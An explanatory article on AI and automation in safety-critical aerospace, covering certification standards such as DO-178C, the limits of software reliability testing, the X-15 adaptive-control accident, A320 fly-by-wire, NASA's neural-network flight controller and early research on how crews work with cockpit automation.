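# Artificial intelligence in safety-critical aerospace systems and how people have worked with it

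## What counts as AI in aerospace and how a system is shown to be safe

Artificial intelligence (AI) in aerospace is software that helps to run aircraft, spacecraft or air traffic control by reasoning from encoded knowledge, planning by search or optimisation, or learning its behaviour from data. Automation is the use of a machine for any task that a person could do, so it includes every AI system on an aircraft, but most aircraft automation contains no AI. Much of this equipment is safety-critical, meaning that its failure can kill or injure people or destroy the vehicle. Before an airline can use this equipment to carry passengers, an aviation authority must certify that its design meets the safety rules. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union.

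### From autopilots to learned models

An autopilot that holds an altitude is conventional automation. Engineers chose a formula that turns an error in height into a movement of the elevator, and the computer applies it many times a second. An adaptive controller also retunes itself in flight. The MH-96, which Honeywell built for the X-15 rocket plane of the 1960s, raised and lowered its gains (the strength of its response to an error) as flight conditions changed. It is a borderline case because its settings depended on what it measured, but engineers had fixed the rule for changing them, so on a strict reading it is not AI.

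Knowledge-based systems are AI in the older sense. Developers encode specialists' knowledge as facts and if-then rules, and the program draws conclusions from them. The Pilot's Associate, an American military project of the 1980s, tried to build an assistant for fighter pilots this way. A planner uses a model of what the vehicle can do to search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. NASA's Remote Agent did this aboard the Deep Space 1 probe in 1999.

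In machine learning (ML), an algorithm fits a program's behaviour to examples, rather than a programmer writing out the rules. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) presents a case study of an ML-based emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft, in which a neural network detects No Entry signs in images from a forward camera and the system warns the crew.

*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024) is a 25-page classification of these techniques by SAE International, an industry body that sets engineering standards. It gives most attention to supervised learning (training on examples that people have labelled) and offers no safety guidance.

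Most of the evidence on how crews work with machines comes from autopilots, flight computers and warning systems, few of which are AI. It is still relevant to AI because a pilot's difficulties depend mostly on how the machine behaves, and much less on whether engineers programmed or trained it. With either kind of machine, a crew can misunderstand what it is doing or will do next (mode confusion), or follow its bad advice and miss problems it fails to flag (automation bias).

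Research on conventional automation applies less well to learned models where its findings depend on predictability. Conventional automation follows written logic, so a manual can list its modes and an instructor can teach what it will do next. A learned model may fail in conditions that look ordinary to a person, in which case experience is a poor guide to when the pilot should doubt it. Autopilots do not fail in that way, so research on them cannot establish how large the difference is.

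### Grading failures

The governing rule for large aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness regulations. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to comply. Engineers list what each function does, then work out what would happen if it stopped or did the wrong thing. They call each outcome a failure condition and grade it by its effects. The grade determines both how rare the condition must be and the design assurance level (DAL), a letter that sets how rigorously the developers must work.

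| Class | Effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Usual DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No target | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or higher workload, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
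| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

The probability is an average per flight hour. Engineers divide the number of times they expect the condition to occur over the life of every aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Failures are graded by how they appear from outside the system, so even complicated software can have simple failures. The FAA gives the example of a device that predicts windshear (a sudden change of wind). Its programs may be complicated, but it can fail only by warning falsely, misleading the crew or no longer making predictions.

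The figure of one in a billion comes from rough estimates British officials made when they certified Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures. Because adding up every hazard on the aircraft proved impractical, they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. It defends the values by arguing that safety in service has been acceptable, and says they are not accident-rate goals.

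A design also needs more than a low estimated probability of failure to be approved. With narrow exceptions, no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however improbable. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless engineers can show that they are independent. This matters a great deal for software, because three computers running the same program share any bug in it.

The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign a probability to crew error in a safety analysis. Engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists must instead check that the crew will recognise a warning and can be expected to act on it in time, using simulator or flight tests if necessary. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may treat the correct response as given. A fault calculation can therefore combine precise figures for valves and sensors with expert judgement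 about the crew.

Two recommended practices from SAE describe how this work is done. ARP4761 covers the safety analyses, including the fault tree. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works down through "and" and "or" branches to the component failures that could cause it. If the event requires two independent channels to fail, and each has a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 10⁻¹⁰. ARP4754 covers the development of the aircraft and its systems as a whole. Under its 2010 edition, which the FAA's *AC 20-174* (2011) accepts, engineers assign one assurance level to a function and another to each item of hardware or software that performs it.

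Hardware items get a level and a share of the probability budget, while software gets only a level. Pai explains that the current guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and concentrate on finding and correcting development errors, with more rigour where the consequences are worse.

### The DO-178C software process

The guidance for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards organisation RTCA publishes and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues as ED-12C. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) traces its history from a first version in 1982 through a complete rewrite, DO-178B, in 1992. DO-178C, finished in 2011, only updated DO-178B, so explanations of the older version's testing rules remain useful.

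Developers start with system requirements that already reflect the safety assessment. They refine these into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then into code. They record a link between each item and the one above it, so an inspector can trace a line of code back to the requirement that justifies it, or trace a requirement forward to its code and tests. The main use of this traceability is to expose code that does something nobody asked for. Some legitimate requirements come from design choices and don't trace to a higher-level requirement. Developers have to document these "derived requirements" so that safety engineers can examine them and testers can test them.

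Testers then write their tests from the requirements rather than from the code, covering both normal operation and abnormal inputs. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, relay two reasons for this. A tester who starts from the code tends to accept whatever it produces as correct, and has no way to notice a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement.

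Once those tests have run, analysts measure how much of the code's structure they exercised. If the tests did not reach some of the code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or that code may not belong in the program. The level determines how thorough the measurement must be.

Suppose a program decides whether an aircraft is on the ground with the line *on_ground := A or B*, where A is true if the left main wheels bear weight and B is true if the right ones do. Below, TF means a test in which A is true and B is false.

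| Coverage | Levels that need it | Tests that would satisfy it | A mistake they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement: every statement runs | A, B, C | TT | *A and B* |
| Decision: the result takes both values | A, B | TF, FF | *A* alone |
| Modified condition/decision (MC/DC): each input changes the result by itself | A | TF, FT, FF | *A* or *B* but not both |

The MC/DC tests work in pairs. TF and FF differ only in A, and the result changes, which shows that A affects it on its own. FT and FF show the same for B. Making each input and the result both true and false is not enough, because TT and FF do that but would not detect a program that used "and" in place of "or".

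Even MC/DC leaves the gap in the last row. With that mistake, an aircraft standing on both sets of wheels would count as airborne. A test written from the requirement, "report on-ground after a normal landing", would find the bug at once. This is a good reason to use coverage only to check tests, never to derive them.

Testing every combination of inputs would close the gap, but a decision with *n* inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC can need as few as *n* + 1 tests. With 36 inputs, MC/DC could need only 37 tests, while testing every combination would take nearly 69 billion, or about 22 years at a hundred tests a second. Expressions this large are rare, but they do occur. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of some 20,000 Boolean expressions in the level A software of five airborne computers from 1995. About four-fifths had a single condition, and two had 36 or more.

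### How long a test would have to run

None of these steps produces a failure rate. For the worst failures, simple arithmetic shows that the finished software can't be run long enough to measure the rate.

If failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the test must last so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

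e^(−10⁻⁹ × T) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours.

That is about 340,000 years without a failure. A thousand copies running at once would still need 340 years. Ten copies that ran for a year without a failure would support a claimed failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high to meet even the target for a major failure.

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made the general case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if software met a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, a single test article would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. They then examined two shortcuts that other researchers had proposed.

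One was to plot how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, then extend the line. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six recorded fixes. According to the fitted line, programmers would have to fix 23 bugs before the program met the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years (the match with the figure above is a coincidence).

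The other shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and have the versions vote on the output. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that the voted system fails in a given hour is about one in a hundred million. If they don't, it could be as high as about one in a hundred. Knight and Leveson had tested independence with 27 versions and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

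Butler and Finelli raised the deeper objection that no feasible experiment could show that very reliable programs fail independently. Suppose versions of a program each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour but fail together at 10⁻⁷. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would then claim a joint failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, several hundred times too low. Airliners carry dissimilar computers, which may well help, but by this argument nobody can measure how much at the failure rates that matter.

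This left a choice between relaxing the requirement and giving up on proving by experiment that a system meets it, and Butler and Finelli liked neither. Aviation in effect gave up on experimental proof, though their paper does not claim to explain aviation's rules. The FAA's own, closely related reason is that exhaustive testing of complex or highly integrated systems is impossible when nobody can determine all the system's states, and impractical when it would take too many tests. Developers may therefore rely on development assurance, the planned work of finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and code. They combine it with a fail-safe architecture, which uses backups, separation and monitoring to limit the effects of any single fault.

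Quantifying software reliability may sometimes be feasible. By Butler and Finelli's own figures, testing would take only 16 days for a system that receives one input a month and that testers can run much faster than real time, although a flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that people who merely follow a standard in such a case may miss chances to reduce risk. He does not expect the method to be practical every time.

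A more awkward objection is that the reasoning linking DO-178C's objectives to safe software is mostly implicit. Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct the argument when they tried to write it out, and they found the steps from evidence to conclusion hard to discern. They also found that the argument depends heavily on the system requirements and on a separate safety process. If the requirements are wrong, software that complies perfectly will still behave wrongly. The best evidence for the approach is its considerable service record, but that record cannot show which of the objectives contribute to safety.

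### Where a learned model does not fit

Much of the safety assessment stays the same when a system uses machine learning, because it doesn't depend on how the system works inside. In Pai's braking example, the pilot is already watching for signs, so losing the alert is a minor failure with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs, and correcting for flight length and the number of signs on an average flight halves that to 2 × 10⁻⁴.

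The difficulties begin with the software steps. Nobody can write low-level requirements that define a No Entry sign pixel by pixel, so training images largely take their place, within an operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Traceability is also lost, because the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, do not correspond to individual requirements. Structural coverage reveals little. A typical network performs the same arithmetic on every image, so one image can exercise almost all the code, and there are few Boolean decisions for MC/DC to examine. An inspector could not tell from full coverage which signs the network will miss.

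Developers of conventional software try to remove every error they can find, but even a finished, properly developed learned model will usually be wrong on some inputs that it never met in training. Engineers call the extent of this its generalisation error. Pai defines the model's failure probability as the total probability, in service, of all the inputs that it gets wrong. A model that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input, so the randomness comes from what the camera happens to see. Pai expects authorities to require an assurance level for learned components and also a numerical target, which conventional software has never had. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* points out that retraining a model on new data may improve it but also reopen its certification.

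With a numerical target, developers can again calculate how much testing they need. To support a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight with 95% confidence, they would need about 15,000 flights' worth of trials without a failure, in conditions that match real service. Recorded images could replace some of the taxiing in these trials. A model whose mistakes could be catastrophic would again need the three billion hours of testing, unless some simpler part of the aircraft catches those mistakes first.

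## Adaptive and digital flight controls, 1959 to 2010

In June 1959 the US Air Force awarded a contract for a flight control system that would retune itself in flight. The result was Honeywell's MH-96, and the X-15 rocket plane was a severe test for it. A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet, the rocket engine pushed it almost out of the atmosphere, and it glided back to land about twelve minutes later. During a flight, the dynamic pressure (the force of the oncoming air per unit area) could range from about 1,900 pounds per square foot to almost nothing, so a tail movement that swings the nose sharply in dense air has no effect at the top of the climb.

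### How the MH-96 set its gains

The usual remedy is to measure airspeed and altitude and look up a suitable gain in a schedule engineers worked out beforehand. The MH-96 used no air data. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes its control loop. When the pilot moved the stick, a simple circuit computed how fast the aircraft ought to rotate. The system compared this rate with the one its gyros measured, multiplied the difference by the gain, and moved the tail surfaces to reduce the difference.

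With a high gain, the aircraft follows the commanded rate closely, even if its designers know little about its aerodynamics. If the gain is too high, each correction overshoots and the system starts to oscillate. The gain at which this begins is the critical gain, and the MH-96 was designed to operate at it. Thompson and Welsh describe the mechanism in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*. A filter passed only signals near the frequency at which the tail's servos would begin to oscillate. Another circuit converted the size of that oscillation into a voltage and compared it with a fixed reference. A motor lowered the gain when the voltage was above the reference and raised it when the voltage was below.

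The method could set the gain too low or too high. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements all contain some of the frequency that the filter passed, so any of them could drive the gain down too far. But a large, slow signal could saturate the electronics and hide the small oscillation that should have reduced the gain. The gain then rose past the critical value, the servos became unstable, and the surfaces swung back and forth as fast as their actuators could move them, in a self-sustaining motion called a limit cycle.

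Pilots valued the MH-96 most outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. The other two X-15s had fixed-gain systems, which usually left the aircraft oscillating as it met thicker air, and a pilot who tried to stop the motion by hand could easily make it worse. The MH-96 damped out most of the oscillation before the aircraft reached thicker air. In the other phases of flight, pilots rated the two kinds of system about equally. They didn't notice the constant response the designers had worked for, because a pilot thinks about what the aircraft should do and moves the stick until it does.

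X-15 pilots did notice that the MH-96 changed how the aircraft handled during landing. The system held the last attitude the pilot had commanded, so the nose no longer dropped as the aircraft slowed, and the pilot had to push the stick when he would normally pull it. Pilots began trimming in a nose-down rotation before the flare so that they would have something to pull against. The change in handling came from the system's rate-command design and would have happened with fixed gains too.

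The electronics were very reliable. In 65 flights NASA counted two lasting failures that affected performance, and the pilot noticed only one of them. The more serious trouble occurred with every component working, when the X-15 briefly became uncontrollable in roll on two flights. The pitch gain had reached its maximum, far above the critical value, and in the incident that NASA describes in detail, a modest pitch command set off a limit cycle. Because the aircraft used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, pitch control used all their available movement, leaving none for roll.

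### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams took off under the B-52's wing that morning in the third X-15, the only one with the MH-96 adaptive flight control system. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident that killed him as the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

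The trouble started with an experiment in a pod on the right wingtip, which held a motor-driven probe that had never run on a high-altitude flight. Managers had not required environmental tests of such equipment because they did not class it as flight-critical. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor began to arc, causing an electrical disturbance that lasted nearly three minutes. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the rest almost second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

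The noise drove the gains down. In the atmosphere this would hardly have mattered, since the aircraft flew acceptably even at minimum gain. But the MH-96 also used its gain as a proxy for altitude, because a high gain normally meant thin air. Above the atmosphere, the X-15 steered with small rocket thrusters. To save their fuel, the system armed them only when the average gain rose above 90% of maximum and disarmed them when it fell below 60%. Because the noise held the gains down, the thrusters on the main stick were off for almost the whole arc above the atmosphere. Honeywell and NASA had seen a similar problem during development, when a sharp stick movement could switch the thrusters off. They had fixed it with a filter and a change to the arming logic, but these changes were not enough here.

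Adams had no warning light to show that the thrusters were off. Unluckily, according to Thompson and Welsh, the thrusters had just rearmed each time he was due to perform a manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded normally.

Lights did come on for the inertial computer and instruments. Six seconds after reporting them, Adams switched his main attitude instrument to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. He then rocked the wings for an experiment, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. Near the top of the climb, he switched to a second stick on his left that controlled the thrusters directly. He could have used it to correct the drift, but his inputs made the drift worse.

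The NASA and Air Force accident board judged that Adams had mistaken a roll reading for a yaw reading. The needles on the attitude instrument showed different things depending on the selected mode. In the precision mode, a needle he was used to reading as heading or sideslip error showed roll instead. Turning the nose does not centre a roll needle, so a pilot who misread it would keep turning. Barshi and colleagues agree that his control movements fit someone reading the instrument in its normal mode. Adams was therefore probably wrong about both the thrusters and the display, a problem similar to what later researchers would call mode confusion.

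The X-15 was sideways to its path as it came down through about 240,000 feet, and it entered a spin at around Mach 5. About ten seconds later the system cut off yaw damping. A circuit meant to detect a broken gyro disconnected the yaw gyro at yaw rates above 20 degrees per second, which the spin exceeded. Again there was no indication in the cockpit.

Some combination of Adams's control inputs and the aircraft's natural stability stopped the spin at about 120,000 feet, leaving the X-15 in an inverted dive. He might have survived the dive, but the large commands and rotation rates of the spin had masked the signals that would have lowered the gains, so the gains were all at maximum. As the air thickened, the pitch axis went into a limit cycle. The tail surfaces swept through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, and the aircraft had no effective damping in pitch or roll.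 The X-15 broke up at about 60,000 feet, 17 seconds after the limit cycle began.

Adams was supposed to switch off the MH-96 when he took up the left-hand stick, and doing so would probably have prevented the limit cycle. He may have been unable to do anything by the time the limit cycle started. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) write in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* that the aircraft's accelerations incapacitated him.

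Investigators have assigned blame differently. The original board concentrated on the misread display and raised the possibility that Adams was prone to vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected him during the climb or the experiments. They put more weight on the design, which hid the failures from him, and on ground control. Every telemetry channel had become erratic one minute into the flight. One controller saw that the transmitted altitude and speed disagreed with the radar, and another reported that the pilot seemed to have a control problem. The radio calls to Adams remained cheerful, and two seconds after he first said he was in a spin, ground control reminded him about his experiment and camera.

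Barshi and colleagues believe that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the ground had aborted it, which seems a little strong. The *X-15 Operations Flight Report* places the first computer warning after engine shutdown, when the aircraft was already coasting upwards, so an abort could only have meant dropping the experiments and watching the attitude. That might have been enough, but the controllers could not see which way the nose pointed, and the board recommended giving them a heading display.

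Thompson and Welsh partly blamed the adaptive system. They wrote that it had worked as designed, but that its designers had not considered this combination of conditions. They doubted that operational aircraft needed adaptive systems, since fixed gains had given satisfactory handling beyond Mach 6 and a simple gain schedule could cover cases where a single gain was inadequate. Their best argument for adaptive systems came from a simulator, in which the MH-96 kept the X-15 flyable after engineers had altered its aerodynamics so badly that a pilot could not control it unaided.

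### From the F-8 to the A320

Part of the X-15's weakness came from how Honeywell's electronics connected to an existing mechanical control system. A pilot could use the mechanical linkage to command more than the electronics could follow, which saturated them. Thompson and Welsh suggested replacing the linkage with an electric stick. In this arrangement, called fly-by-wire, the stick sends signals to a computer, which moves the control surfaces.

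In May 1972 NASA flew an F-8 fighter controlled by a digital computer, with the mechanical linkage removed. The aircraft used a single computer from the Apollo programme, with a three-channel analogue system as backup. From 1976 three identical digital computers took over and compared their outputs, so that two working machines could outvote a faulty one. Because all three ran the same program, they could share a bug, so in the 1980s NASA used the F-8 to test a small, separate backup program.

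The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire. Its flight controls are conventional automation and contain no AI. They use fixed formulas, called control laws, to turn stick movements and sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces. The gains in these formulas change with speed and configuration according to schedules that engineers set and tested in advance, roughly as Thompson and Welsh had recommended.

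In normal law, moving the sidestick fore and aft commands a load factor (how many g the aircraft pulls), and moving it sideways commands a roll rate. The computers also keep the aircraft within set limits, which is called envelope protection. If the pilot pulls the stick fully back, the computers hold the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, at its safe maximum. They keep the load factor between −1 g and 2.5 g with the flaps up, and limit the bank angle to 67 degrees. If sensors or computers fail, the aircraft switches to a simpler law with less protection.

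| Law | What the sidestick does | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Commands load factor and roll rate | Load, angle of attack, speed, pitch and bank |
| Alternate | Commands load factor, but moves the roll surfaces directly | Load; the rest weakened or lost |
| Direct | Moves the surfaces in proportion | None, only warnings |
| Mechanical backup | Nothing; the crew use the rudder pedals and the stabiliser trim wheel | None |

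Supporters of a hard limit argue that it lets a frightened pilot pull back as hard as possible to avoid a mountain without stalling or overstressing the aircraft. Critics argue that the limit depends on accurate sensor data, and that a crew used to full protection may not realise when that protection has gone.

Airbus faced the same landing problem as the X-15. With a control law that holds the flight path, the pilot doesn't have to keep pulling back during the flare, as in an older aircraft. The A320's computers restore this need by gently lowering the nose near the ground. X-15 pilots had produced the same effect by hand, using the trim to lower the nose.

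Two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs) share control of the elevators, ailerons and spoilers. The two types came from different manufacturers and use different processors. Each computer has a command channel that drives the surfaces and a monitoring channel that checks it, and the two channels run separately written programs. If the channels disagree for long enough, the computer stops performing the affected function and another takes over. Four of the five computers can control the elevators. This arrangement guards against a fault in one processor design or one program, as long as the different teams don't make the same mistake.

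### Twenty-seven programs, one specification

Knight and Leveson tested that condition in the 1986 experiment that Butler and Finelli cited. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, separately wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. Each program had to examine radar points and decide whether to launch an interceptor, and had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

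Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 130 inputs. Some of the shared failures occurred because certain inputs, such as awkward geometric arrangements of points, were harder to handle correctly, and several programmers made different mistakes on them.

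Critics fairly objected that students are not professional avionics teams, and one small problem cannot establish a failure rate for flight software. Knight and Leveson claimed less than some of their readers did. They rejected the assumption that versions fail independently for this problem, but did not conclude that separate versions are useless. Voting can still make a system safer, but engineers cannot calculate how much safer from the versions' separate failure rates.

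The A320's separately written programs have a similar limit, because a mistake in the requirements can affect every program written from them. Different processors and compilers remove some other common causes of failure, but dissimilar computers still need a high design assurance level.

### The A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from the crew. The autopilot stayed engaged and the aircraft lost height only briefly, but it diverted to Tampa, where ambulances took at least fifteen people to hospital. Four weeks later Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and that about 6,000 A320-family aircraft might need a fix. EASA issued an emergency directive the same day. The agency named a malfunction of an elevator aileron computer (ELAC) as a possible contributing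 factor and warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits.

A high-energy particle that strikes a memory cell can turn a 0 into a 1. The program is still correct and the hardware is undamaged, but the computer uses a wrong number. Designers have known about this for decades and protect against it with error-correcting memory and repeated checks. Most of the fleet needed only a return to an earlier version of the ELAC software, which took a few hours per aircraft, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. The success of the software change suggests that the later version had weakened a defence against bad data.

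The recall suggests that redundancy is not a complete safeguard. The A320 had spare computers, dissimilar programs and nearly four decades of service behind the design. Spare computers help once the system has recognised a fault, but an elevator can move in a fraction of a second. The danger therefore depends on how much a corrupted value can do before a monitor catches it. A neural network stored in the same kind of memory would face the same hazard, since its weights are also numbers that can be corrupted.

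### Neural networks on the F-15

NASA returned to adaptive control with the Intelligent Flight Control System, which used machine learning in the strict sense and flew on a modified F-15 fighter between 1999 and the late 2000s. NASA wanted the system to keep a damaged aircraft controllable, the use that results from the X-15 simulator had supported most strongly.

The first version used networks that engineers had trained on the ground with aerodynamic data and that did not change in flight. These networks estimated how strongly the aircraft would respond to each control in a given flight condition, and the controller used the estimates to calculate its commands. A second network was meant to learn corrections in flight, in case damage had made the estimates wrong.

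The second version dropped the attempt to estimate the aerodynamics. A conventional controller computed the commands, and a network added a correction that depended on how far the aircraft's response differed from the response the designers wanted. In simplified form, each weight *w* changed at the rate

dw/dt = −G (e·b + L·|e|·w)

where *e* is the error in the response, *b* is the input that the weight multiplies, *G* sets the speed of learning and *L* pulls the weight back towards zero. The first term keeps adjusting the correction for as long as an error persists. The second stops the weights from growing without bound. A large *G* adapts quickly to damage but can also chase noise or start an oscillation, which is the same compromise that the MH-96 made with its single gain.

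NASA used software to simulate damage to the aircraft. In one test the software held one of the two stabilators (the moving tailplanes) still, which makes the aircraft roll when the pilot only wants to pitch. In another it made the aircraft less stable in pitch by changing the response of the canards, the small surfaces ahead of the wing. Pilots then tried to hold formation with another aircraft, with the learning switched on and off, and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is excellent and 10 means that control will be lost.

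Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, who reported the flights for NASA in 2007, found that with the stuck stabilator, adaptation generally improved the pitch response but introduced a tendency to pilot-induced oscillation in roll. In such an oscillation, the pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft's motion and amplify it. A pilot also adapts, learning within seconds how an unfamiliar aircraft responds to the stick. If the controller is changing at the same time, each has to adjust to the other's changes.

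The problem was not limited to one aircraft. *Flight Test Evaluation of a Loss of Control Mitigation System* reports that NASA's flight tests of adaptive controllers had revealed a potential for such oscillations, and describes a device meant to prevent them. The device reduces the strength of the pilot's commands when an oscillation is likely. It also pushes back through the stick so that the pilot knows it is active, a cue Adams did not have when the MH-96 changed his controls.

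The learning neural network on the F-15 had several safeguards. Engineers bounded its weights and ran the experiments in a limited part of the flight envelope, where a wrong command would do less harm. A limiter allowed the network's correction to change slowly but not suddenly. If the correction kept hitting the limit, the system disconnected the experiment and returned the aircraft to its conventional controls. Later engineers built on the same idea, calling it run-time assurance.

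Researchers at NASA Ames and West Virginia University also developed confidence monitors. One kind used Bayesian statistics to estimate how uncertain the network's output was, and another checked whether current conditions resembled the network's training data. These monitors give useful warnings about the network, but they do not measure how the controller and the pilot interact, which was where the difficulty lay in the stabilator test. A correction could have low estimated uncertainty and still make the aircraft harder to fly.

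### Learning in flight against frozen models

Since then, civil projects that use machine learning have mostly trained the model on the ground, frozen its weights and tested the result. The rules give them a strong reason to do this, because each test described in the previous section is evidence only about the program tested. If the weights change after take-off, the aircraft is flying with a controller that nobody has tested, and two aircraft that left the factory identical will soon differ. Pai's numerical target would also lose its meaning.

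Engineers can prove mathematically that some adaptive controllers stay stable, and such proofs are the best reply to this objection. But the proofs rest on assumptions about the aircraft, and real actuators have speed limits, delays and lost motion. Engineers discovered how these affected the MH-96 only when they connected it to real hardware.

Adaptive control also has limited benefits in ordinary flight, where an airliner with scheduled gains has little room for improvement. Thompson and Welsh wanted designers to show a distinct advantage over a simpler system before accepting the extra complexity. Adaptation is useful after severe damage or an unforeseen failure, but such events are rare and designers cannot fully test for them. A frozen model cannot adjust to damage that its training data left out, so freezing has risks too, but certification makes the risks of bad adaptation much easier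 to see.

Engineers have kept using adaptive control where they could limit it. NASA's Space Launch System, a rocket too large to test by trial flights, has a conventional controller and an added adaptive law that multiplies a single gain, much as the MH-96 did. Engineers first tried the law in flight on an F/A-18 fighter, where it suppressed an airframe vibration that they had deliberately made unstable.

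## Automated airliners and the study of their crews, 1980 to 2000

The computers installed in airliner cockpits in the 1980s were conventional automation, not AI. Besides the autopilot, they included an autothrottle, which set the engine power, and a flight management system (FMS), which stored the route and steered the autopilot along it. According to FlightGlobal, airlines wanted less work for the pilots and more accurate flying, and wide-bodied aircraft could now operate without a flight engineer. Airlines also hoped for fewer accidents. Investigators attributed more than half of all accidents to human error, so automating a task seemed a way to remove the errors people made in it.

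### Wiener and Curry's doubts

Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, questioned that hope without denying the benefits. Their best example of a benefit was the ground proximity warning system (GPWS), which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground. Such accidents fell sharply after the US Congress required the device in 1974. But Wiener, an engineering professor in Miami, and Curry, a NASA researcher, also collected cases in which a device had moved an error elsewhere or created a new one.

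In March 1979 a Nord 262 commuter aircraft took off from Los Angeles with a device designed to detect a loss of engine power and feather the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air. The device was meant to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine after a failure. A hose in the sensing mechanism broke, and the device feathered the right propeller although its engine was running normally. The crew then shut down the left engine, and people died when the aircraft ditched in the Pacific.

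Other cases involved false alarms and bad data. A false stall warning went off as a DC-9 was about to lift off at Denver. The crew abandoned the take-off, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Both pilots had experienced false stall warnings before, but they could hardly assume that this one was false too. Another crew entered a southern latitude as a northern one before departure, and the navigation computer accepted it.

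Wiener and Curry worried most about equipment that stops working without anyone noticing. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light. The autopilot disengaged and the aircraft slowly descended. An altitude alert sounded, but nobody noticed the descent before the aircraft hit the ground. Wiener and Curry suspected that moderately reliable equipment might be the most dangerous kind. Pilots expect trouble from equipment that often fails, and they rarely have to catch a fault in equipment that almost never does. Moderately reliable equipment works well enough for pilots to trust it, and they may then be unable to cope when it fails.

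They also distinguished automatic control from automatic monitoring, which people tended to confuse. A machine can control the aircraft while the pilot monitors it, or it can monitor the pilot, as a warning system does. Designers can choose independently how much of each to automate. More monitoring by machine has drawbacks, however. The Boeing 707 had 188 warnings and cautions and the 747 had 455, and a single fault could set off many of them.

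Wiener and Curry thought cockpit automation might already have gone too far, but their evidence could not settle the question. Incident reports record the occasions when equipment misled a crew, but not the flights on which an autopilot did better than a tired pilot would have. The cases therefore prove that automation creates new errors, but not whether it creates more than it prevents.

### Bainbridge's ironies

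Three years later, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave a more general reason to expect trouble. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but designers make mistakes too, and they leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. That usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

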